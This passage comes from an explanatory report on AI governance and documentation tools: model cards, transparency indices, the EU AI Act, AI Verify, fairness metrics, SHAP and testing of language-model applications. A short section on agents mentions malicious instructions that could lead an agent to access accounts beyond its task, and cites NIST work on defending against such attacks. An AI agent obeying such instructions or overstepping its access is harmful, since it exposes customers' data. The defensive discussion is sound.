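| Factors | Groups and conditions that could affect performance | Sex, age, type of employment, unemployment rate |
| Metrics | Measures and cut-offs, with reasons | Share of borrowers who repaid whom the model would have refused |
| Evaluation data | Test data, and why the developer chose them | 20,000 loans made in 2024, the latest with known results |
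| Training data | The same for training data, where the developer can disclose it | 180,000 loans from 2022 and 2023, all approved by version 2; unemployment never exceeded 5% |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Men 10%, women 16%; combinations not tested |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them | "Fairness matters to us, and we considered ethical issues throughout development" |
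| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | Retest if unemployment passes 5% |

The training-data entry would help an engineer who takes over the model in a recession. She would learn that the data cover no period of high unemployment and omit people version 2 refused. She probably couldn't work out either fact from the model itself.

The entry on ethical considerations meets the template's requirement but gives the reader no information, because any lender could write the same sentence about any model. A useful entry would say that the model wrongly refuses women more often than men, that the team hasn't found the cause, and that loan officers should re-examine refusals close to the cut-off.

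The lender also needs to test combinations of groups. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 6% of younger men, 14% of older men, 14% of younger women and 6% of older women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 10% for men, women, younger people and older people alike, so testing age and sex separately would miss the disparity.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for software that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so an old card would have misled users of the new version. But users had reported the problem before the researchers wrote the card, so the example is better evidence that cards can record problems than that they can prevent them.

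Developers of language models have since extended the format into system cards. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its instructions and content filters as well as the underlying model, so a system card usually covers the whole product and describes attempts to make it misbehave. In March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged model cards as an inspiration for its GPT-4 system card. Some later system cards have run to more than 100 pages, which leaves room for much more evidence but makes a busy engineer at the lender less likely to read it all.

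### Whether writers notice problems

Documentation could improve a system in three ways, and the evidence for each is different. Writing it could make developers notice problems, reading it could keep users from misusing a model or dataset, and publishing it could let outsiders check a developer's claims.

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the field's few controlled experiments on people writing model cards. The researchers built DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, where data scientists keep code and notes together. DocML displays the model-card sections beside the code, explains each one, links to good examples and warns the writer about empty sections.

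The researchers randomly divided 16 people who had shared models before into two groups of eight, one with DocML and one without. Everyone had just learned about model cards. Each person received some code and a poor model card and had about 40 minutes to choose between two models, develop another and update the documentation.

Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, and none of the others did. If the tool had no effect, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers had also planted three inconsistencies in the card. The DocML group corrected 9 of a possible 24 and the other group corrected 10, so the tool seems to have broadened what people wrote about without making their documentation more accurate.

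Two of the three people who wrote about ethics recorded that the model used race and ethnicity. A later reader would want to know this, but recording it doesn't change the model. The experiment therefore suggests that prompts affect what developers write down, but it doesn't show whether developers then build better models.

Prompts also have to suit the way a team works. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers had 14 practitioners at one large technology company answer datasheet questions. The practitioners' usual documentation was largely ad hoc, and they wanted a template they could adapt and fit into their existing work.

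### Whether users avoid misuse

Poor documentation causes trouble for users. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, cite a study of data problems in 53 AI projects in India, Africa and the United States. Insufficient documentation helped trigger the problems in 20% of cases, and some teams wasted time on the wrong data or had to abandon datasets.

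Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps. Twenty-three engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning a system to recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour on a fictional jewellery chain's security cameras. The sample data were 171 photographs of faces, about 71% of people who appeared to be men and 89% of people who appeared to be white. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random.

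Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, such as biased data or a lack of consent, compared with four of the 12 without one. If the datasheet made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. Four engineers, all of whom had the datasheet, also suggested replacing the dataset.

Boyd wrote the experiment's datasheet and candidly noted that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source and that their subjects might not have agreed to this use. A real dataset's creator might be less candid. But three of the six times the datasheet led someone to notice a problem, the person was reading a technical passage, such as the description of how the creators selected the photographs, so plain facts about data can evidently be enough to reveal a problem.

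Asking the engineers directly also worked. Boyd interviewed them afterwards and eventually asked whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named one. The only person who never did had a datasheet but hadn't opened it. The lender could get some of the benefit with little effort by having a colleague ask that question at each design review. But an engineer who notices a problem may still choose a bad solution. One planned to darken the skin in existing photographs to make the data more diverse.

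Outside experiments, users see only what developers chose to write. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 1 October 2022, only 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (42.8%) had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify the sections in each card.

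| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most cards had neither a limitations section nor an evaluation section, the two that a user most needs to avoid misusing a model. Cards for popular models included these sections more often, but even among the top 100, most had no section on limitations. Bhat and colleagues read 132 model documents by hand and found that only 32% described situations in which people should not use the model.

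More recent samples have similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that dataset creators documented intended uses best and data collection and processing worst. The lender's missing applicants are a collection problem, so a typical dataset description would probably leave them out.

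*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 265 documents from Hugging Face and GitHub in which developers discussed ethics. Developers mostly gave brief descriptions of how a model might misbehave and listed restrictions on its use. They wrote much less about reducing the risks, and their suggestions were rarely concrete enough to act on. For example, a developer might warn that a model "may be biased" without saying which groups to test.

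Liang and colleagues also ran a trial to see whether cards affect users. A Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes on each of 42 detailed cards for popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models.

Downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the second batch, with no significant change in the comparison group. For the 26 models in the first batch, they rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the comparison group's 2.4%. The researchers suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because the second batch's follow-up period started only a week later and would have included the same holiday.

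Downloads are also a poor measure of misuse. If a clear warning persuaded a lender not to download an unsuitable model, the trial would have counted that as a failure even though the card had worked. A better trial would give users a task and several models to choose from, then count the users who chose an unsuitable one.

### Whether outsiders can check claims

Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing models on public datasets so that other people can repeat the tests. The lender can't publish its customers' loan records, so an applicant would have to trust the lender's reported error rates unless an auditor or regulator had access to the data. A law can partly solve this problem. New York City, for example, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish summaries of independent bias audits.

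Suppliers of large language models often disclose too little for anyone to check their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores suppliers of foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as writing a lender's letters, on 100 indicators of transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training computing power, and how people use their models after release.

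Some of the fall probably comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that individual companies also became less open, and that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. But Meta was also scored on the harder 2025 criteria, so it is uncertain how much less open the company became.

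The differences between companies in the same year are easier to interpret. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored highest. Since some companies reached 75, the others could probably disclose much more than they do. The lender could use the index to choose a supplier that will answer its questions, but a high score doesn't mean that the supplier's model is good.

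The EU has made some of this documentation compulsory. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, a category that includes most large language models. Suppliers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The main documentation duties differ by reader:

- Regulators can request technical documentation on how the supplier trained and tested the model, including the results.
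- Companies that build the model into their own systems must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
- The public gets a summary of the content the supplier used for training.

Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt from the duties to regulators and other companies, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

If the lender builds its own letter-writing system on a general-purpose model, it is entitled to the information that suppliers must give companies, which should reduce the guesswork that hampered the Norwegian trial of the EU's assessment list. Refused applicants gain less, because a summary of training content won't help them check whether a letter gives the right reason for the refusal. The duties also allow suppliers to tell regulators much more than the public, so scores on the transparency index could stay low even if every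 supplier complied.

### Documentation as a formality

There is evidence that documentation often becomes the compliance exercise practitioners fear. Gao and colleagues found many projects with identical text about ethics. In an example from Bhat and colleagues, a company wrote only one thing about ethics in its card, that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model, even though other inputs can stand in for race.

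Many shared models are modified versions of another model and inherit its weaknesses, so copying the warning from the original model's card can be correct. But the copied text can't cover what the modification changed, which is what a user of the new version most needs to know.

McMillan-Major and colleagues point out a more serious risk, that developers will document a harm to justify it. The lender could truthfully record that its model wrongly refuses 16% of creditworthy women, release the model unchanged, and cite the card as proof of its openness.

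Defenders of documentation reply that better tools and incentives can prevent this. Tools can fill in sections. Of the 639 Hugging Face cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that model-building software appeared to have generated. But Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the creators to stop and think. Each position makes sense for different entries. Software can insert the lender's version number, training dates and error rates more reliably than a tired engineer, but someone still has to decide whether a gap of six percentage points is acceptable and explain why.

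Incentives are harder to get right. Hugging Face calls each model's description a "model card" and offers training in how to write one, yet Bhat and colleagues found that its cards contained about as much of the recommended information as GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards. Cards from companies and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format were more complete. But these groups may already have been more inclined to document their models well, so the difference doesn't show that an incentive would lead others to write more complete cards.

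McMillan-Major and colleagues suggest that organisations require documentation from anyone who submits a model or dataset. This would produce more model cards but might not make them more honest. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose its creator to legal risk. If a lender writes that its model rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men and that nobody knows why, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use that sentence in court. The lender's own lawyer may therefore prefer a vague statement about fairness.

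The lender could counter this pressure by having someone outside the development team check the card before each release. The reviewer would recalculate one figure and ask the developers what they changed because of another figure. This might take an afternoon. It would catch a card copied from the previous version, and developers who expected the check would have a reason to write entries that someone can test.

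## Testing toolkits for fairness, robustness and explanation

Engineers usually calculate the figures for a model card with testing software. Singapore's AI Verify combines such software with a checklist. The government launched it as a pilot in May 2022 and released the code as open source in June 2023. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, now maintains it.

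The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 process checks under 11 principles. Safety has 17 checks and transparency has 15, while fairness has six and explainability only one. Each check pairs something an organisation should do with the evidence that it was done. For one transparency check, the lender would write a policy on what to tell customers about its models. The policy itself would be the evidence, but it wouldn't show whether refused applicants understand their letters.

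The technical tests cover three of the principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. According to Analytics Drift, a trade publication, the tests in the 2022 toolkit came from existing open-source libraries, namely AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn for fairness, SHAP for explanations and the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit for robustness. The lender can run the tests on its own computers, so its customers' data stay in-house.

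Like NIST's framework, AI Verify has no pass marks. *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI website, explains that businesses set their own benchmarks and show that their systems meet them. *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information, 2022) adds that the toolkit doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias. The toolkit's main contribution is a common way of calculating results. If two lenders both report a six-percentage-point gap, a reader can at least find out whether they measured the same thing.

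### Three fairness metrics

AI Fairness 360, from IBM, and Fairlearn, from Microsoft, both split a model's results by group and calculate metrics for each. They also include methods for reducing the gaps. Three of the most common metrics, for two groups of loan applicants called A and B, are:

- Equal approval rates, or "demographic parity": P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). The lender approves the same share of each group.
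- Equal error rates, or "equalised odds": P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B), and the same for applicants who would not repay. Creditworthy people have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, and so do people who would default.
- Equal precision, or "predictive parity": P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B). An approval is an equally good sign of repayment in each group.

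Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 600 would repay, and in group B, 400 would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

In group A, the model approves 480 repayers and 80 non-repayers. In group B, it approves 320 repayers and 120 non-repayers. The error rates are equal, but the approval rate is 56% in group A and 44% in group B, and precision is 86% (480/560) in group A and 73% (320/440) in group B.

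The ratio of the approval rates is 0.79. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from American hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Eight more approvals in group B would raise the ratio to 0.8 but would hardly change how the lender treats that group.

The lender could use a different cut-off for group B to equalise one of the other metrics. The figures below show what might happen.

| | Repayers approved | Non-repayers approved | Approval rate | Precision |
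|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 56% | 86% |
| Group B, equal error rates | 80% | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| Group B, equal approval rates | 88% | 35% | 56% | 63% |
| Group B, equal precision | 54% | 6% | 25% | 86% |

If the lender equalized approval rates, it would lend to 32 more creditworthy people in group B, but also to 88 more people who would default. If it equalized precision, it would refuse 46% of creditworthy applicants in group B instead of 20%.

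### Why the metrics conflict

A better choice of cut-off can't make the conflict go away. For any group, the three quantities fit together as follows:

repayers approved ÷ non-repayers approved = (repayers ÷ non-repayers among applicants) × (share of repayers approved ÷ share of non-repayers approved)

In group A, the odds of repayment are 1.5 and the true positive rate is 4 times the false positive rate, so the lender approves 1.5 × 4 = 6 repayers for every non-repayer. In group B, it approves 0.67 × 4 ≈ 2.7. If the error rates are equal, the factor of 4 is the same for both groups, so any difference in repayment rates among applicants makes precision differ too. With equal error rates, precision can be equal only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model approves nobody who would default.

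Chouldechova (2017) derived an equivalent formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which examines scores for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated in each group, so that of the people who score 70%, about 70% repay.
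- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

All three fairness criteria can hold exactly only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal repayment rates. A similar limit applies to approximate versions of the criteria.

Equal approval rates conflict with equal error rates when one group has a higher repayment rate. If the model approves repayers more often than non-repayers, and at the same rates in both groups, it will approve a higher share of the group with the higher repayment rate.

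The lender therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Equal error rates give creditworthy people the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but only if repayment records are a fair measure of who is creditworthy. If group B repaid less often because earlier lenders charged its members higher interest, equal error rates would preserve some of the effect of that treatment, and the case for moving towards equal approval rates would be stronger. Equal precision mostly benefits the lender, since it makes approved loans equally safe in each group.

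The lender also can't calculate error rates from its ordinary records, because they don't show that it refused 120 creditworthy people in group A and 80 in group B. They will eventually show only that 480 of its 560 borrowers in group A repaid, and 320 of its 440 in group B. Group B therefore looks riskier, and an engineer might respond by raising its cut-off, which would move the results towards those in the last row of the table.

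AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the documentation for the current toolkit, lists eight fairness metrics for models like the lender's, but these are four pairs of complementary metrics. For example, the share of repayers the model approves and the share it refuses always add up to 100%, so a five-point gap between groups in one means a five-point gap in the other. In the loan example with a single cut-off, four of the eight metrics are exactly equal across the groups and the other four differ by 13 percentage points. A lender that reported only the four equal metrics would mislead its readers, even though the figures were accurate.

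The Foundation has also added Veritas, a fairness toolkit for financial services, which can show how fairness and performance change with the cut-off. This would be more useful than a single score to the lender, which could then see the trade-offs between fairness and performance before choosing a cut-off.

### Whether bias-mitigation methods work

Methods for reducing bias work at one of three stages: they change the data before training, the training process itself, or the decisions afterwards.

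"Reweighing", one of the methods in AI Fairness 360, gives each combination of group and outcome in the training data a weight. The weight is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. In the loan example, half of the 2,000 applicants belong to group B and half would repay, so if the two were unrelated, 25% of applicants would be repayers in group B. The real figure is 20%, so each of them gets a weight of 1.25. Repayers in group A get a weight of 0.83. After weighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 50%, so a model trained on the data is less likely to treat group membership as a sign of risk.

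*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 methods across eight decision tasks. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced the model's performance in 53%. In a quarter of cases, both fairness and performance got worse. No method was best in every case, and the results depended on the task, model type and metric.

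An engineer who applies one of these methods without testing the result therefore has only about an even chance of making the model fairer. The drop in performance is less clearly a failure, because the study measured performance against the outcomes in the data. If those outcomes reflect past discrimination, a fairer model will agree with them less often. Singer, Brecker and Sunyaev (2024), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, also note that removing bias from training data can reduce performance.

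*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2024), by several of the same researchers, tested 11 methods. When a method improved fairness for one attribute, such as sex, fairness for another that it had ignored, such as race, got worse in 57.5% of cases on average. The lender would therefore have to repeat its tests for every group it cares about, including combinations of groups.

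Cruz and Hardt (2024), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that earlier studies often compared fairness methods unfairly, because the methods started from different models or aimed at different degrees of equality. After correcting for this across thousands of models, they found no method that offered a better combination of accuracy and equal error rates than the simplest approach, training the most accurate model possible and then adjusting the cut-off for each group.

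The simplest approach is also easy to explain, which helps engineers. It is less useful to the lender, because separate cut-offs are the kind of deliberate difference in treatment that NIST's Playbook warns may be unlawful discrimination. Lenders may keep using the more complicated methods for legal reasons, even if those methods are technically no better.

All of these comparisons used existing datasets, so they measure efficacy and don't show how many people received fairer decisions from a real lender.

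### Small changes and shifted data

One kind of robustness test checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the input changes slightly. If f(x) is the decision on application x, the model is robust at x when f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a small distance ε of x. For example, an applicant who earns $40,000 should normally get the same answer as an otherwise identical applicant who earns $40,050.

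Any useful credit model will fail this test for some applicants, because some will always be close to the cut-off. Engineers therefore look at how many decisions change, and how large a change in the input it takes to alter one.

The other kind of robustness concerns shifted data, where the whole population or the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. A model is robust in this sense if its accuracy on the new data is at most some small amount δ below its accuracy on the old data. In a recession, for example, more of the lender's applicants have low incomes, and someone with a given income and debts may also be less likely to repay than before.

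A model can pass a test of robustness to small input changes and fail a test of robustness to changes in the applicant population. In the extreme case, a loan model that approves everybody is perfectly robust to small input changes, because nothing an applicant writes affects its decision. But if a recession reduces the share of applicants who would repay from 90% to 75%, the model's accuracy also falls from 90% to 75%.

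The opposite failure, where a model stays accurate as conditions change but small differences in input flip its decisions, is less dramatic and easier to miss. Suppose a model refuses anyone whose debts exceed $10,000, and many applicants owe about that much. A difference of one dollar could decide hundreds of cases. The model's overall accuracy might still be the same in a recession as in a boom, because it is an average and doesn't measure how stable each decision is.

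AI Verify's robustness test for models that use tabular data covers small changes to the inputs. An algorithm searches for altered inputs that would change the model's decisions, and the software compares accuracy on the original and altered data. The result is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the alterations, since a large enough change to an input should change the decision. The toolkit has separate tests for image classifiers, which use corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones.

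Neither would tell the lender much about a recession. If it has no loans from an earlier recession to test on, it could lower everyone's income in its data by 10% and see how its predictions change. This is only a rough substitute, because the lender has to guess how repayment would change.

### What SHAP calculates

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the credit for a single prediction among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings according to each member's contribution.

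The software starts from the model's average prediction and reveals an applicant's details one at a time. Each detail moves the prediction up or down. Because the size of the move can depend on which details came first, the software averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of input i, n is the number of inputs, S is the set of inputs revealed before i, v(S) is the prediction when only those inputs are known, and the sum covers all n! orders in which the inputs can be revealed.

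Suppose the lender's model has two inputs, income and missed payments. The average estimated chance of repayment is 70%, and one applicant's is 40%. The model would estimate her chance at 62% from her income alone and 50% from her missed payments alone.

Her income lowers the estimate by 8 points if revealed first and by 10 if revealed second, so its SHAP value is the average, −9. Her missed payments lower it by 20 if revealed first and by 22 if revealed second, for a value of −21. Together they account for the full difference of 30 points, as SHAP values always do. Ten inputs would have over 3.6 million possible orders, so the software uses approximations or shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

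This is useful for checking refusal letters. If the letter to this applicant gives low income as the main reason, an automatic comparison with the SHAP values would catch the mistake.

SHAP values depend on which applicants the software uses for comparison. To estimate what the model would predict from income alone, it fills in the missing details from other people's applications. For a high earner with a few missed payments, income might count in her favor when she is compared with all applicants, but against her when she is compared with approved applicants only. SHAP values also describe only the model. If the model has learned something false about missed payments, the values will show how much that lowered the score, but not that it is false.

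AI Verify includes SHAP along with two kinds of chart that show how predictions change, on average, as one input varies. The charts are better for finding odd patterns across all applicants, while SHAP is better for explaining why one applicant was refused.

### How engineers misread the results

The calculations in these toolkits are mostly sound, and many of the mistakes happen when people interpret the results. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists work with explanation tools, including SHAP, and surveyed another 197. The participants often trusted the charts too much, and few could accurately describe what they showed. Some invented reasons for suspicious behaviour in the model instead of investigating it.

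Suppose, for example, that thousands of the lender's applications gave no age, and somebody filled in the average, 38. A chart might then show that 38-year-olds are unusually bad risks. The chart would be correct, but an engineer might assume that people of that age have young children and large mortgages, and so miss the fault in the data.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues found that some participants tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring sensitive features such as sex. This usually fails because other inputs can act as proxies for the missing features. It is safer to keep sensitive features out of the model but available to the people who test it.

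Balayn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners for *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* They found that many ran every metric in the toolkit without understanding what each one meant or whether it was appropriate, then used the metrics they had picked to argue that the model was fair. Because fairness metrics are bound to conflict, a lender that tries enough of them will usually find one that makes its model look fair.

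These studies show the kinds of mistake people make but not how often they make them at work, since the samples were small and people may be more careful with their employer's model than with a researcher's. Deng and colleagues, reviewing practitioner studies, report that people still repeatedly over-trusted explanation tools between 2023 and 2025, and that practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often didn't understand crucial differences between the metrics. Use of the toolkits grew over the same period, so more people can now make these mistakes.

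One proposed remedy is for the software to explain each metric's assumptions and when to use it. Singer and colleagues propose building trustworthy-AI techniques into the cloud platforms where developers train their models, because existing tools are separate and mostly address one or two qualities each. They identified 34 groups of techniques in 39 research articles, but did not test whether a combined platform leads to better systems.

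Better explanations would probably help someone who is confused, but not someone looking for a flattering number. To discourage the latter, the lender could commit to its metric before testing, as Microsoft's teams must with their limits. It could also occasionally put a known error into a copy of the data and check whether its engineers find it.

### Testing language models

AI Verify's original toolkit handles tables and images, so the lender could use it on the credit model but not on the letters. In May 2024 the AI Verify Foundation launched Project Moonshot to test applications built on language models. It can run a standard set of questions on an application and supports red-teaming.

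Moonshot follows a set of voluntary guidelines called the Starter Kit. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the five risks the kit covers as inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. According to the foundation's *What’s next?*, an earlier version covered only four risks and did not include biased decisions.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* points out that a model that scores very well on standard benchmark questions may still fail once a company connects it to its own data and filters. The lender's language model, for example, might be very good at general knowledge and still give the wrong reason for a refusal.

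The AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot in 2025 to learn how companies could test whole applications. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the Foundation matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and someone other than its developer or deployer had to test it. The applications included a hospital's system for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot and a tool that drafts emails for Standard Chartered's wealth managers.

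Inaccuracy was a priority in at least 15 of the 17 cases, and unfair bias in at least five. MIND Interview, whose tool screens job candidates, chose to measure approval ratios by sex, race and the two combined. For Standard Chartered's emails, the testers measured how often a draft invented or contradicted facts, and how similar drafts from the same input were. The lender could use the same two measures for its letters.

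Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding suitable test data. Historical records were scarce or needed work, so many testers wrote new cases or had a language model generate them. Most used only a few hundred cases, partly because deciding what to test had taken so much time.

The testers' 300 prompts are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. In a guest article in the pilot report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. It actually takes about 92,000, assuming the prompts are independent. With 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only about 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and with 300 it is about 3%.

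Most of the testers graded answers using both human reviewers and "LLM-as-judge", in which one language model grades another's output. Automated grading makes large tests practical, but people have to check a sample of the grades, and the judge's instructions need to be worded carefully. The Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean either that the source supports a statement or only that the source doesn't contradict it. The lender needs the first meaning, because under the second a refusal letter could pass if it gave a recent change of address as the reason, even though the lender's records had nothing about addresses.

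The hospital application shows a way to depend less on judges. It extracted facts from a patient's reports and recommended follow-up care under a medical guideline. The testers first compared only the final summary with a doctor's version. They then added a check on the extracted facts and another that used ordinary code to run those facts through the guideline's decision tree. If the final recommendation was wrong, they could tell which step had failed.

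The lender could do the same with its letters, checking first whether the system picked the right reasons from the credit model and then whether the letter expressed them correctly. If the system picked the wrong reasons, a better language model wouldn't fix the letter.

The pilot produced much more evidence about how to test than about whether testing works. The organisers deliberately didn't ask for the test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. The report therefore can't show how many applications passed, what the companies fixed, or whether users were better off. No two firms tested the same application independently to see if their results agreed. Participants wanted standards that would give the same result for the same system whoever tested it, which suggests that results could still depend on the tester.

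The Foundation has since started a longer-running programme to match companies with testers, and another that accredits testing firms for 12 months at a time. Accreditation covers a firm's technical competence and finances, among other things, but not continuing supervision of a system or later changes to it, such as a replacement language model.

### AI agents

Testing gets harder when a system takes actions as well as writing text. An AI agent can look up records, use other software and send messages in a series of steps. Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a language model to direct such steps, so the pilot offers limited experience with them.

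If the lender let its letter-writing system search customer accounts and send the letters itself, testing the finished text would no longer be enough. An accurate, well-written letter might go to the wrong person, or the agent might have opened accounts it had no reason to see. The AI Verify Foundation considers tests of the intermediate steps necessary for agents but often optional for simpler applications.

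Deliberate attacks are a further problem, because an agent that follows a malicious instruction can do more damage than a chatbot that repeats one. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft report that focuses on attacks against agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and covers unsolved problems in defending these systems. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reports that the previous edition warned that defences were still developing.

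The draft is a shared vocabulary meant to inform future standards, and engineers still have no agreed test that an agent can pass. But if testing firms described their work in NIST's terms, the lender could compare their reports much more easily, because it could see which kinds of attack each firm had tried and which it had left out.

Even if many test attacks fail, the next attack may succeed, which is why NIST recommends continuous monitoring. The lender can also rely less on the tests by restricting what the agent can do. If the agent can read only the account it is writing about, and a staff member must approve each letter before it goes out, an attack that the tests missed will do far less harm.

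## What the frameworks cover and leave out

The lender could adopt all six frameworks described so far, because they serve different purposes. The last column of this comparison covers Singapore's AI Verify and the fairness toolkits from IBM and Microsoft.

| | EU guidelines and question list | NIST framework 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft's standard, version 2 | Model cards and datasheets | Testing toolkits |
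|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Expert group set up by the European Commission | US standards agency | International standards bodies | Microsoft | Researchers | Singapore's government, IBM, Microsoft |
| Legal force | None, though the AI Act covers many of the same subjects | None | None | Binding on Microsoft's product teams | None, unless a law or customer requires documentation | None |
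| Intended user | A mixed team, including lawyers and managers | The whole organisation | Managers, who may hire an auditor | Product teams | The developer, then the next user of the model or data | Data scientists and testers |
| Stage | During development or in use | From planning to operation | All the AI work within the chosen scope | From before development until after release | Datasheets from data collection, model cards at release | Mainly once there is a model to test |
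| Robustness | Questions about attacks and changed conditions | Tests before release, monitoring afterwards | General controls on testing and monitoring | Written operating ranges and an acceptable error rate | Results under different conditions | Accuracy after small changes to inputs |
| Fairness | Choose a definition after considering others | Compare groups and set an acceptable difference | Part of the impact assessment | Set a maximum difference between groups | Results for each group | Several metrics for each group |
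| Transparency | Explain decisions to users | Document the system and test its explanations | Inform interested parties | Tell customers about limits, and test whether people understand outputs | The document itself | Calculate what drove each prediction |
| Numerical limits | None | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses | The team chooses, in writing | None | The user chooses |
| Who checks | The organisation itself | The organisation itself | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate | Reviewers inside Microsoft | Readers, where they have the means | Whoever runs the tests, sometimes an outside firm |

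None of the six frameworks sets a number that the lender's model would have to reach. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) compared five approaches to managing AI risk, including NIST's and ISO's, and listed only the EU's AI Act as mandatory. Even the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

### Finding the fairness conflict and settling it

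In the earlier example, a single cut-off gave two groups of applicants equal error rates but approved 56% of one group and 44% of the other. No choice of cut-offs could equalise every measure of fairness between the groups.

An engineer would be most likely to discover this with a toolkit, because the software calculates several metrics at once. AI Verify, for example, would show her a gap between the groups on some metrics but not on others. She might still think the gaps were a fault in the model, because she couldn't tell from the figures alone that some gap is unavoidable.

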